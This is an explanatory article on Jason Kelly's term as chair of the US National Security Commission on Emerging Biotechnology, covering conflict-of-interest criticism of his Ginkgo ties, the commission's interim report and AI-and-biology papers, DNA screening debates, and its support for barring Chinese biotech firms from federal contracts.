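# Jason Kelly and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

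## Kelly's term as chair and the conflict-of-interest dispute

Jason Kelly is the co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a publicly traded Boston company that engineers living cells for other companies. From 30 December 2022 to 12 September 2024, he was the first chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary 12-seat body that advises the US Congress on what advances in biotechnology mean for defense and national security. Kelly kept his company post and his shares while he was chair, and in early 2023 some ethics specialists objected. The commission issued an interim report under Kelly and its final report under his successor, Senator Todd Young of Indiana.

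The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Interim Report* (2023) defines biotechnology as the application of science and engineering to the use of living organisms, their parts or their products, modified or unmodified. Emerging biotechnology means new knowledge in that field or new uses of existing knowledge. *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, gives the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example. Biomanufacturing means making chemicals, materials, food or medicines with living cells or their parts, often yeast or bacteria. The interim report also extends "national security" beyond the military to economic competitiveness, food and energy supply, and the resilience of supply chains. That remit covers nearly all of the biotechnology industry, including Kelly's own company.

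### How Congress set up the commission

Congress created the commission in December 2021 through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, the yearly law that sets military policy. *Sec. 1091. National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* makes it an "independent commission in the legislative branch" and directs it to examine and make recommendations about emerging biotechnology as it bears on the Defense Department's missions and activities. The section lists eleven subjects, including the risks of military use, ethics, international standards, data sharing, research money and the workforce. The overall charge leans toward growth, since Congress asked what "methods, means, and investments" would advance and secure the industry, not whether the government should help it.

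The commission has 12 seats. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of each chamber's armed services committee appoint two commissioners each, one a sitting member of their own chamber and one from outside Congress. The Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate party leaders appoint one each. The two committee chairs jointly pick the commission's chair, and the two ranking members pick the vice chair. Commissioners from outside Congress must come "from private civilian life" and be recognized experts in emerging biotechnology, in its use by policy makers and military leaders, or in national security policy generally.

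The commission cannot regulate anyone or hand out money. Federal agencies must give it information on request, and it sends its reports to the congressional defense committees and the president. It also drafts bills, but a member of Congress has to introduce them.

The biotechnology commission was modeled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired until it closed in 2021. Two military veterans in the House, the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Seth Moulton, pushed for the new commission. In a testimonial on With Honor Action's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, Moulton says they had seen the results of the AI commission and of a similar one on cyberspace. With Honor Action is an advocacy group that works with veterans in Congress. Schmidt also joined the new commission.

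### Ginkgo and Kelly's appointment

Ginkgo began in 2008 and grew out of its founders' doctoral work at MIT. Kelly (2021) said in *Testimony of Jason Kelly* that the company had over 500 employees and was worth more than $4 billion. By March 2024, it had over 1,200 employees.

Ginkgo mainly sells research. A company that needs help with a drug candidate, or wants a microbe that produces a particular chemical, can hire Ginkgo instead of building its own laboratory. In *Written Testimony of Jason Kelly*, Kelly (2024) told a House committee that Ginkgo runs customers' experiments in a large automated facility it calls the Foundry and keeps a store of reusable biological data, so each research campaign costs less as the number of campaigns grows. He listed work for Pfizer, Merck, Roche, Boehringer Ingelheim and Moderna. Ginkgo also has customers in chemicals, food and energy, according to the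 Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*.

Ginkgo's other line of business is biosecurity, which involves preventing, detecting and responding to deliberate or accidental releases of harmful biological agents. Its customers in this business are largely governments. Ginkgo tests aircraft wastewater for pathogens at six US airports, and Kelly told the committee that this testing had detected one COVID-19 variant 42 days before it appeared in US clinics. The company has also worked with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on an AI tool to detect engineered microbes.

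Federal policy affects Ginkgo both directly and through its customers. The government funds or takes part in some of the company's work, and public money for biotechnology research or biomanufacturing would probably leave its customers with more to spend. Ginkgo welcomed the commission in a post on its website when the Senate passed the defense bill in December 2021. The post predicted that the commission would lay out a strategy for American leadership in the global bioeconomy and promote synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, which is Ginkgo's business. It also thanked by name the four committee leaders who would appoint the first eight commissioners. Kelly held one of those eight seats by 18 March 2022, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Named to National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2022). None of this is unusual in Washington, but it suggests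 that Ginkgo had an interest in the commission's work.

In June 2022, With Honor Action (2022) wrote to the party leaders, urging them to make appointments to the other four seats. The original law had given the appointers 45 days, after which their power to fill a seat would lapse and the commission would shrink. Inside Defense reported that the last four members were named nine months after the first eight, but the commission still had its full twelve members.

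The same announcement made Kelly chair. It came out on Friday, 30 December 2022, judging by ExecutiveGov's (2023) report the following Tuesday. The formal choice belonged to Jack Reed and Adam Smith, the Democrats who then chaired the two armed services committees, though all four committee leaders put their names to it. The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, came from the National Security Council, where she had coordinated development of a national biotechnology and biomanufacturing initiative. The commission held its first official meeting in April 2023 and met every four to six weeks after that.

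### The dispute of early 2023

The dispute over conflicts of interest began with Schmidt, before the commission had met. On 13 December 2022 the Office of Senator Warren (2022) sent Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin a letter about Schmidt's conflicts of interest on defense advisory panels. The letter cited a CNBC report that he had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. Seventeen days later Schmidt was on the biotechnology commission's roster. On 31 January 2023 CNBC reported that he held stakes in several biotech companies through a venture capital firm, First Spark Ventures, and would not have to sell them, according to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech commission*. The permission applied to members generally. CNBC's headline, which the Mammoth Times reprinted as *Google's ex-CEO Eric Schmidt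 tapped for federal biotech commission* (2023), continued "that allows members to keep biotech investments".

Kelly was more open to conflict-of-interest charges than Schmidt because he ran a biotech company while chairing the commission. On 17 February, STAT's *Ginkgo CEO chairs biotech commission, Medtronic overuse, & what's a 'free' vaccine?* (2023) reported that he would stay on as chief executive and keep a 6% stake, then worth more than $100 million. Critics feared that companies' interests could come ahead of national security. One ethics lawyer pointed to the word "independent" in the statute and told STAT, "This is not an independent commission." A news brief in the journal Nature Biotechnology, *Biotech commission accused of conflicts of interest* (2023), described a group of influential industry executives and investors who were helping to shape Pentagon biotech spending, and reported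 wide concern about the lack of a conflict-of-interest policy.

Some of this is overstated. Three of the 12 commissioners fit the description of executives and investors: Kelly, Schmidt and Alexander Titus, who had moved from Google Research to the gene-editing company Colossal. Four were sitting members of Congress: Young, Senator Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Most of the rest were former officials, including Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon finance chief, and Dawn Meyerriecks, a former CIA deputy director. Angela Belcher headed MIT's biological engineering department. "Independent" probably refers more to the commission's position outside the existing committees and agencies than to its members' finances. The same law also calls for experts from private life.

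Wanting industry knowledge is a good reason to put an executive on the commission, but a weaker reason to make him chair. Zakheim qualified through his background in defense policy, as could many people without a biotech company. Congress could also have learned what Kelly knew by calling him as a witness, as two other panels did.

Some conflict-of-interest rules did apply. Under section 1091, commissioners who aren't members of Congress count as federal employees. A clause mainly about gifts also requires commissioners to follow the ethics rules for Senate and House staff. The commission may accept donated services, goods and property, but not money. It must document what it accepts and avoid conflicts of interest or the appearance of them. Whoever appointed a commissioner can remove that person for cause if three quarters of the members agree. But the section has no specific rule for commissioners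 who own part of a biotech company. It doesn't require them to sell their shares, publish a list of their holdings or recuse themselves from discussions.

The AI commission, by contrast, was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside panels that advise the executive branch. Warren's office reminded Austin that the act made the defense secretary responsible for having members' interests checked against conflict-of-interest statutes and other federal ethics rules. Congress made the biotechnology commission a "legislative advisory committee" instead, and section 1091 does not assign anyone to check its members' interests. The stricter arrangement was no guarantee, though, since Warren's letter was a complaint about how the executive-branch system had handled Schmidt.

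John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar at Santa Clara University, told STAT that the commission's link to Congress made the conflict-of-interest problem smaller. The university's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics posted his comments in *Ginkgo Chief Jason Kelly is Chairing a Federal Biotech Advisory Group*. He said most commissions of this kind advise the executive branch, where regulators can turn advice into policy immediately. Because Congress is slow, this one would be "like one step removed" from policy, and its members might wait years to learn whether Congress had taken their advice. Pelissero saw nothing unethical in setting up such a body, and added that Congress probably wants people immersed in the industry.

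He is right about the speed of Congress, but the commission was closer to legislation than he suggested, because four commissioners sat in Congress and could introduce its bills themselves. The commission also advised the executive branch. In September 2023, while Kelly was chair, commissioners wrote to the commerce secretary, urging her to favor biotechnology when awarding regional technology hubs. In November they wrote to the defense secretary, urging him to favor it within a fund for domestic military production. Both officials had money to direct, a situation Pelissero had distinguished from advising Congress. According to the interim report, the commissioners asked for investment in biotechnology generally and nothing for Ginkgo in particular. A chair who stands to gain along with a whole industry is a milder problem than one who steers a contract to his own firm, and nobody in the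 2023 coverage accused Kelly of steering contracts to Ginkgo.

STAT's newsletter carried no reply from Kelly or the commission. Kelly later drew a formal line between his two roles when he testified before the House committee on competition with China in March 2024. He opened by telling members that he was there as Ginkgo's chief executive "and not in my capacity as Chair". The line was thin, and the members knew he chaired the biotechnology commission. A few weeks earlier, members of the same committee had toured Ginkgo's Boston headquarters, a visit that Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) publicized, and in the testimony Kelly told them that Ginkgo's Foundry "stands to be a national asset". In *Dr. Jason Kelly*, a piece for the trade site Bio.News, he also used his role as chair to invite biotech companies to send the commission their ideas on regulation and on how federal agencies could work with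 them.

### Departure

On 12 September 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) announced that Young would take over as chair. Kelly thanked his colleagues for their support "as I return to focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo", the only reason he gave for leaving. He also thanked Representative Mike Rogers for the opportunity to serve, which suggests that Rogers, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2022, had appointed him.

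Reed and Rogers, who by then chaired the two armed services committees, thanked Kelly for "the past eighteen months", which roughly matches the time since the first official meeting. Kelly had been chair for more than twenty months and a commissioner for about thirty. The two chairmen did not mention the dispute, but they treated Kelly's tie to Ginkgo, which had troubled the ethics lawyer, as a large part of his value. They described firms such as Ginkgo as "integral" to the government's work in biotechnology and national security, and they called Kelly's perspective invaluable.

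Kelly gave up his seat as well as the chair. Under section 1091, commissioners serve for the life of the commission, so he could have stayed on as an ordinary member. By the final report in April 2025, the commission's *About the Commissioners* listed 11 members, the original roster without Kelly. The law provides for filling a vacancy in the same way as the original appointment, but the seat stayed empty. The commission's website still listed the same 11 people in September 2026, three months before the commission was due to dissolve.

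## The 2023 interim report and the papers on AI and biology

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology sent Congress its interim report in December 2023, eight months after its first official meeting. Kelly and vice chair Michelle Rozo signed the foreword. They argued that the United States still led the world in biotechnology, but that China was spending billions to overtake it and AI was speeding up the race. They pointed to semiconductors and 5G as examples of what happens when a country waits to act.

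The commission divided its work into preparing the government, accelerating innovation and protecting against misuse. Preparing the government meant simpler regulation, more federal staff who understand biology, and a Pentagon that buys biotechnology products instead of focusing mainly on bioweapons. The innovation work included research funding, biological data, factories and training. The work on misuse covered deliberate attacks, accidents and ethical limits.

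The plan has about ten pages on innovation and three on misuse. In June 2024 the industry's trade association, BIO (2024), quoted Kelly as putting 70% of "our effort" into enabling technologies and 30% into national security. He may have meant the commission's effort, which would be an odd split for a national security commission.

### What the commission proposed and what it only planned to study

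Most of the interim report is a research plan listing what the commission was "considering" or "exploring". Its firm proposals were three draft bills, endorsements of four existing bills, and three letters about money. The bills lean toward agriculture because Congress was then renewing the Farm Bill, the law that sets US farm policy.

The Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act was the most ambitious of the three drafts. The United States has no single biotechnology law. Since 1986, the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have divided the regulation of products under laws that mostly predate modern biotechnology. A virus-resistant tomato can fall under all three. The Department of Agriculture reviews plant health, the FDA reviews food safety, and the EPA regulates the tomato's resistance as a pesticide. The bill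 would put the regulators on one committee under the White House science office. Within 180 days, the committee would have to publish a single process for identifying engineered organisms that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Each agency would then decide how to use that process in its own reviews. The bill would exclude human medical research and anything that the FDA alone regulates.

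The Agriculture and National Security Act would give the agriculture secretary a senior adviser for national security and require a report every two years on weak points such as foreign purchases of farmland and dependence on imported supplies. The Agricultural Biotechnology Coordination Act would create an office in the Department of Agriculture to coordinate biotechnology policy and answer developers' questions. These modest bills create posts, committees and reports, but none sets aside money for the industry.

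Commissioners had sponsored three of the four bills the commission endorsed. Senator Todd Young's bill, for example, would create a synthetic biology center in the Department of Agriculture.

Besides writing to the commerce and defense secretaries, the commissioners wrote to the congressional appropriations committees in October 2023. Both committees had proposed cutting the Defense Production Act account, from which the Pentagon wanted to spend $200 million on biomanufacturing capacity. The commissioners asked for the highest possible funding for the account. As evidence of need, they described a US company that was making drug ingredients in Europe because it couldn't find adequate facilities at home.

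The letter to the commerce secretary was followed by a better result, though it may have made no difference. Of the 31 regional technology hubs that her department named that October, 11 were related to biotechnology, but the commissioners had written only a month earlier, and biotechnology was already one of the program's focus areas.

Shortly before BIO's convention in June 2024, Kelly asked companies for ideas in a Bio.News article, *Teaming up to build our bio future*. He wrote that commissioners in Congress had introduced the farm proposals and that the House had put some of the commission's ideas into its annual defense bill.

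The commission was still deciding how to reform regulation more broadly. Its options were small fixes to individual laws, one unified review process, or a mix of mandatory coordination and separate reviews. It was also still studying AI, biological data and DNA screening.

### Why data limits AI in biology

Proteins carry out many of the functions of a cell, and what a protein does depends heavily on its three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory is slow, and scientists have done it for only about 100,000 of the billions of known protein sequences. An AI model trained on the known structures can predict a new protein's shape from its genetic sequence. A drug developer can then compare many candidates on a computer and test only the promising ones in the lab. The commission expected this to save time and lead to more effective medicines.

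Kelly explained how a language model learns in *Biotech 101* (Schneider and Ottinger 2024), an interview that the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk conducted with him and Rozo as chair and vice chair. The model guesses a word hidden from a sentence. When the guess is wrong, the training process adjusts the numbers inside the network, and it repeats this over billions of sentences. A model can learn from genes in the same way, because a bacterial gene is a string of perhaps 800 letters. Kelly predicted that AI would become superhuman at designing DNA long before it did at designing contracts. He argued that humans invented contracts and are good at them, whereas nobody can read DNA fluently.

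Guessing hidden letters can teach a model which sequences look natural, but it doesn't directly teach the model what a gene does. Kelly discussed this problem later in the interview, in ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*. Image models needed pictures labeled, for example, "dog" or "balloon", and biology models need genes labeled with their effects. Producing those labels requires experiments. Kelly thought the key question was who would build such datasets first.

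He wanted the government to help create shared public datasets like ImageNet, a free collection of labeled pictures, and Common Crawl, a free archive of web text. He said no venture capitalist would have paid for ImageNet, because the benefits went to the whole field. This is a good argument, and AlphaFold supports it. Google trained that protein-structure model on the Protein Data Bank, one of the few large shared databases in biology.

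Kelly called the hoped-for breakthrough biology's "ChatGPT moment" and wanted it to happen in the United States. Rozo doubted that everyone would notice it. She said companies own most of the tools and data, so the breakthrough could happen inside one firm and become visible only later, for instance through a fall in the roughly 95% failure rate of drugs in clinical trials. In his Bio.News article, Kelly wrote that Congress had set up the commission so that the United States would reach this moment first. That can't literally be true, because Congress created the commission almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

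In its interim report, the commission said it wanted to help experts adopt AI tools, make sure there was enough good and varied biological data to train them, and find out what safeguards the tools needed. Its plans for data were the most developed. It was cataloging datasets held by the government, companies and the public, and looking for ways to keep useful ones available. As a warning, it cited two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that had ended without passing their data to anyone with the money to preserve it. It also planned to examine whether health privacy law protected Americans' genetic information well enough. On safeguards, it said little more than that AI systems could be misused and that it needed to understand which protections to adopt.

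### The January 2024 papers

In January 2024, the commission's staff issued four short papers on AIxBio, their label for the combined use of AI and biotechnology. The National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) reprints all four. The commissioners gave input, but according to a notice on the first three papers, the contents aren't necessarily official commission positions. According to the notice on the fourth, its policy options are ideas under consideration.

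In the introductory paper, the staff list three risks. The first is that the United States might fail to use AI in biotechnology and lose ground to competitors. The second is that models might give wrong answers and waste laboratory time. The third is that someone might use AI to make or spread a harmful biological agent. This is a very broad use of the word "risk", since it covers slow adoption and failed experiments as well as bioweapons.

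The paper on risks concentrates on harmful agents. Its authors asked what kind of tool someone was using, how skilled that person was, and what he or she intended. They compared chatbots such as ChatGPT with biological design tools, which are models that learn from biological data and predict or design things like proteins. Their grading of the dangers came out like this:

| User | Chatbots | Biological design tools |
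|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Could make novices think they know enough to build a bioweapon | No current concern, since amateurs probably can't use the tools |
| Expert | No current concern | Could design more harmful pathogens or ones that evade screening and detection, with a small chance of harmful designs by accident |

The staff concluded that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. A chatbot might tell someone which mutation makes a virus spread faster, but that information was already in published papers. Putting the mutation into a virus takes hands-on training, which the staff said a chatbot couldn't provide.

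This was too relaxed even for early 2024. The same paper credits chatbots with helping experts troubleshoot experiments, which is part of what hands-on training is for. It also lists help with brainstorming new pathogens or ways to disperse them as an advantage for experts, but finds no risk of concern in the same box of its grid.

The staff admitted that the evidence was limited. Few studies had measured how much any model helped someone produce a harmful agent, and nobody had shown that the risky sequences generated by design tools would work outside a computer. The staff also recognized that the barrier for amateurs might not last. The drug-discovery company Recursion had just announced a chatbot that could operate biological design tools, although only its own employees could use it.

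Experts have since become more worried. At a January 2026 meeting of AI and biosecurity specialists, which commission officials attended, participants broadly agreed that advances in AI and biology were reshaping biological risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the security risk of AIxBio as being as severe as its civilian benefits are large. Neither the meeting nor the paper directly tested what chatbots add, but the January 2024 grading now seems to describe an early generation of tools.

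The last paper, the commission's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), lists 11 options, seven of them meant to promote innovation. These include a central office to collect and standardize biological data, supercomputing time for biology, and a national network of cloud labs (automated laboratories that outside researchers can use remotely). The staff also suggested a consortium of government, industry and universities, and a working group with close allies.

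Two options deal with oversight. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could oversee an independent group that assesses the risks of AI models, and agencies could work with journals on guidance for publishing potentially harmful code. The remaining two would have the intelligence agencies assess future threats every year and an executive office compare the United States with its rivals. The staff wanted that comparison partly so that the country wouldn't lose its competitive advantage because of safety rules. None of the 11 options would clearly require a company to test a model before releasing it.

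### DNA screening, wastewater and the joint response

A dangerous design on a computer can't infect anyone unless somebody makes the DNA. Most researchers can order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier. DNA synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. In the interim report, the commission found no codified best practices for this screening, or for safeguards inside the machines that make DNA. Some companies screened anyway, without federal incentives. The commission planned to study how to codify good practice and who should be responsible for it.

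It mentioned wastewater monitoring in a single sentence, as an example of technology that could detect biological threats early. Infected people can shed a pathogen before they see a doctor, and many never see one, so testing sewage can reveal an outbreak before clinics do. That can leave more time to respond to an attack, though monitoring can't prevent one.

On 9 April 2024, four organizations that work on biosecurity responded jointly to the interim report and the policy paper: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biology program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) praised the three lines of work and particularly welcomed the passage on wastewater and DNA screening. They also supported many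 of the staff's policy options, including the consortium, the cloud labs and better data.

Their main objection was that screening and monitoring come late. They wanted the law to require developers of highly capable AI models to test them for pandemic risks before release. At a minimum, the tests should show whether a model makes it easier to bring back potential pandemic viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. They kept this list short because they hoped to leave most AI work in biotechnology alone. They wanted a federal agency to audit the results, but admitted that it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to do so, or to act if a model turned out to be dangerous.

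A 2023 White House order on AI had introduced a screening requirement for DNA orders in federally funded life-sciences research. Hopkins and colleagues also wanted Congress to require every DNA supplier to screen all orders and customers, and every buyer to use a supplier that screens. Otherwise, a malicious customer can look for a supplier that doesn't.

Some of their sharpest comments were about the staff's other ideas. They wrote that relying on journals to hold back dangerous code would be "a failed strategy" because researchers would already have shared the information with collaborators. They wanted identity checks and activity logs in place before a national network of cloud labs opened, or at least at the same time, because cloud labs reduce the skill needed to run an experiment and operators have limited ways to verify what is in customers' samples. They also objected to using comparisons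 with rival countries as the main guide to safety rules.

The joint response was stronger than the staff papers on biosecurity because it identified the most important dangers and specified who should be required to do what about them, while the commission was still deciding what to study. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that researchers and companies were still asking Congress for mandatory screening in 2026. The White House released a national policy on the subject on 5 November 2026.

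### Kelly's testimony and Ginkgo's products

Kelly made his fullest public argument about AI and biosecurity on 7 March 2024, when he testified to the House committee on competition with China, expressly as Ginkgo's chief executive. He called Ginkgo's automated laboratory, the Foundry, a "data factory" for generative AI. Developers of English-language models could start from huge amounts of existing text, he said, but biology has no equivalent of the Library of Congress. Some of the missing data has to come from sequencing microbes in nature and the rest from experiments. An automated lab can run those experiments in large numbers, feed the results to a model, and test what the model designs. Ginkgo had announced a partnership with Google Cloud in 2023 to build such models, and Kelly expected a new building to increase the company's data output at least tenfold.

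He described the same bottleneck to ChinaTalk but proposed a different remedy. In that interview he complained that too much biological data was proprietary and asked for public datasets. He told the committee that Ginkgo's labs and its own data were the infrastructure the country needed. The two positions are compatible, since the government could pay a company like Ginkgo to generate public data. But a public dataset would affect the rest of the industry very differently from one that Ginkgo controls.

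Kelly compared biosecurity to computer security. Early computer systems were fragmented and hard to protect, he said, but security improved as businesses moved to large platforms with standard protocols, regular updates and controlled access. He thought biotechnology platforms could play a similar role. The analogy works for access, because a large laboratory can check its customers and keep records, but less well for response. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and people must agree to take it. Hopkins and colleagues' worries about cloud labs also apply to large biology platforms. If the checks fail, the platform gives a malicious customer skills that he or she would otherwise lack.

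Kelly also described Ginkgo's "bioradars", its monitoring stations for pathogens. His main example was the COVID-19 variant that Ginkgo's airport testing had caught 42 days early. He said the company averaged more than 150 samples a week from aircraft and city sewage and analyzed them within 48 hours of receiving the data. Programs with governments or airlines based in Ukraine, Qatar and Rwanda helped it gather information on more than 105 countries. Six weeks' warning is valuable, but laboratories everywhere were already looking for new versions of this virus. The example doesn't show that the same system would catch an unfamiliar or engineered pathogen as quickly.

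The commission's themes overlap extensively with Ginkgo's products. Ginkgo produces the kind of biological data the commission wanted more of, and it sells governments wastewater monitoring, the commission's example of early detection. The staff proposed a network of automated labs, and Ginkgo runs one of the largest. Simpler rules for engineered microbes would probably help Ginkgo's agricultural customers too. Given the earlier dispute over Kelly's conflicts of interest, a reader could easily take this overlap as proof that he steered the commission toward his company.

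These similarities don't show that Kelly influenced the commission, because other people held the same views, including some with no stake in Ginkgo. Fellow commissioner Eric Schmidt made the "ChatGPT moment" argument in TIME, and the four organizations behind the joint response supported data collection, cloud labs and wastewater monitoring while asking for stricter rules than the commission had proposed. Kelly may have brought some of these ideas to the commission, but an expert in synthetic biology would probably have held most of them even without running Ginkgo. The three bills the commission drafted in 2023 did not cover AI, automated labs or wastewater.

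## The call to bar Chinese biotech companies from federal contracts

The commission took a firmer position on Chinese biotech companies than it had on AI or DNA screening. On 31 January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) wrote to the leaders of a Senate and a House oversight committee, urging Congress to stop the federal government from buying products and services from "concerning Chinese biotechnology companies".

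The commissioners didn't name a bill, but one was already before Congress. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced the BIOSECURE Act that month. In a statement posted by Vote Smart, its House sponsors welcomed the commission's endorsement of "the policy behind" the bill.

The bill would stop federal agencies from buying from a "biotechnology company of concern" or from hiring a contractor that used such a company's equipment or services to do the agency's work. The second restriction gives the ban most of its reach, because few agencies buy directly from Chinese laboratories but many of their contractors might.

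### The commissioners' argument

The commissioners based their case on BGI, a Chinese company that sells DNA-sequencing machines and services. They argued first that Chinese law requires companies to share data with the government. If so, BGI can't reliably promise its customers privacy, whatever its managers intend. The commissioners also cited BGI's state support, including a ten-year, $1.5 billion loan in 2010, as well as its partnership with the Chinese military. The Pentagon had put BGI on its list of Chinese military companies in 2022.

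Their main example was NIFTY, BGI's prenatal test, which more than eight million women in 52 countries had taken. The commissioners cited press reports that BGI had stored data from the test in a government-funded gene database and had worked with the military on several studies, one of them about ethnic minorities in China. They argued that a large collection of genomic data was a strategic asset, "particularly when coupled with advances in artificial intelligence". They didn't explain the link, but they presumably meant that AI needs biological data for training.

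A federal purchasing ban would keep BGI away from samples that US agencies and their contractors handle, but it wouldn't stop BGI from testing pregnant women in other countries.

The ban was also meant to protect BGI's competitors. The commissioners feared that China would use subsidies to drive American suppliers out of the market, and they compared BGI to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress had used purchasing bans to get Huawei's equipment out of US 5G networks, but by then the company was well established in the American market and removing its equipment was expensive. The commissioners wanted Congress to act before removing Chinese biotechnology companies became similarly expensive.

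They also admitted that a ban alone could make research harder or more expensive, because American researchers need "reliable and cost-competitive access" to what BGI, WuXi and similar companies sell. They asked Congress to consider ways to support US companies that offer the same products. The letter mentions WuXi, the other main target of the BIOSECURE Act, only in this caveat.

### The missing names

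The letter has signature lines for eight of the twelve commissioners: Michelle Rozo, Todd Young, Stephanie Bice, Paul Arcangeli, Dawn Meyerriecks, Eric Schmidt, Alexander Titus and Dov Zakheim. It has none for Kelly, Alex Padilla, Ro Khanna or Angela Belcher.

The commissioners didn't explain the four missing names in the letter. Tang (2024) didn't report a reason either in *U.S. lawmakers are trying to bar Chinese biotech companies*, an Associated Press article that quotes the commission's views on BGI. Kelly may have recused himself because Ginkgo competes with BGI abroad, but that is a guess and wouldn't explain the other three. Party isn't much of an explanation either. Padilla and Khanna are Democrats and the two members of Congress with signature lines are Republicans, but the bill had prominent Democratic supporters. The missing names don't show that anyone disagreed, because the letter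 presents its position as the whole commission's.

### What Kelly said about China

Five weeks later, Kelly testified to Gallagher's committee as Ginkgo's chief executive. The transcript is in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Growing Stakes* (2024). Gallagher asked the three witnesses to answer yes or no whether taxpayers' money should go to Chinese biotech companies that commit human rights violations and work with the Chinese military. The other two witnesses said no. Kelly said, "Commit human rights violations, no." He didn't mention the military, though that may mean nothing in such a quick exchange. He didn't say whether he supported the BIOSECURE Act, and nobody asked him directly.

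Kelly was much more definite about BGI. In his written testimony, he said that Ginkgo saw BGI "everywhere" in its work abroad, and that BGI seemed to be giving countries equipment and services for free. Israel, for example, had relied on BGI to expand COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. At the hearing, he cited a Washington Post investigation that had found BGI setting up sequencing centers in more than 20 countries. Gallagher asked if this was like Huawei's approach to telecommunications. "Very much so," Kelly said, and added that "once they're in, it's hard for us to get in." By "us," he could have meant the United States or Ginkgo, which was expanding its own pathogen monitoring abroad with Illumina, an American sequencing company.

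The commissioners had written about human DNA, but Kelly told Gallagher he was more concerned about who collected the genomes of viruses. He said COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, and he called the failure to establish where the virus came from the largest intelligence failure since 9/11. If other countries rely on a Chinese company to detect outbreaks, the United States may have to rely on it too. Kelly thought the risks were too serious to leave detection to "untrusted partners".

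This concern is reasonable, because a government could hide an outbreak more easily if it influenced the laboratories looking for one. But Kelly gave no example of BGI hiding or changing a result. A ban on US federal purchases also wouldn't remove BGI from laboratories in other countries, though an affordable American alternative like the one Ginkgo was selling might.

On WuXi, Kelly raised concerns about the manufacture of biologics, which are drugs made by engineered living cells, rather than about data. He said China's share of world production had risen from 7% in 2018 to 15% in 2022, while the American share had fallen from 35% to about 30%. The 30% figure covers all of North America, so the comparison is rough. He argued that keeping an industry is much easier than rebuilding it after losing it, as the United States had learned with semiconductors.

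His remedy was milder than the bill's, though. He saw "no problem if a Chinese manufacturer built a site in the U.S.", because a drug factory is less useful for spying than communications equipment. The bill covered BGI, WuXi AppTec and their subsidiaries, so it presumably would have applied even to a WuXi factory in the U.S.

Kelly also wanted some cooperation with China. He said both countries have signed the Biological Weapons Convention and both have nuclear weapons, so neither gains from a world full of biological weapons. As AI makes the technology more widely available, he said, both also have an interest in keeping terrorists and other groups from using it. He said a global monitoring regime was "maybe" an opportunity to work together. The South China Morning Post's *Time to 'cut off' US outbound investment in China biotech firms* reported the idea without the "maybe".

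That proposal is hard to reconcile with his warning about Chinese disease monitoring. The two could be compatible if each country ran its own laboratories and shared the results under common rules, but Kelly didn't say how the regime would work. Another witness, Charles Clancy of the research nonprofit MITRE, was doubtful. He said trust in China had eroded over pandemics, a subject on which everyone would normally want to collaborate.

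### Objections to the ban

The strongest objections concerned WuXi AppTec, a Shanghai company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. It earned more than 60% of its revenue from its US business in the first half of 2023, whereas BGI described its American income as relatively small. Rachel King, then chief executive of the trade association BIO, told senators that the bill would "do untold damage to the drug development supply chain", both for medicines already on sale and for those in development. WuXi AppTec was a member of BIO. Clancy had no such tie and opposed giving taxpayers' money to companies that work with the Chinese military, but he told the committee that BGI and WuXi succeed because "they offer a superior product in many cases". He wanted American companies to become good enough to replace them.

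The case against WuXi AppTec was mostly about its ties to the Chinese military and Communist Party. Gallagher said that it operated a genetic testing center set up in coordination with the military. His committee also reported that the company had a management committee staffed with party and military officials. WuXi's chairman, Ge Li, replied that the company posed no security risk and had no human-genomics business. If it had no such business, the commissioners' argument about genomic data hardly applied to WuXi. The bill treated WuXi and BGI alike, although the data argument was strongest against BGI and the harm from a ban would come mostly from losing WuXi.

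King also objected to naming companies in a law, saying it set a precedent for punishing companies "without necessary and appropriate review". Gallagher responded by asking the Justice Department to look into whether BIO was acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to National Review's *Gallagher Exposes Group That Lobbied against Chinese Biotech Ban*. At the hearing two days later, he called King's letter "embarrassing". Neither the request nor the remark answered her point about review.

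Some researchers worried about lost collaboration. Abigail Coplin, who studies China's biotech industry at Vassar College, told Tang that a country can't stay competitive in biotechnology by "walling off others". She feared that a preoccupation with military uses would hinder efforts to cure disease and feed people. Ray Yip, who founded the China office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also expected the rivalry to slow medical progress. Tom Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations accepted that some restrictions might be needed but wanted them limited to military concerns and the security of genomic data.

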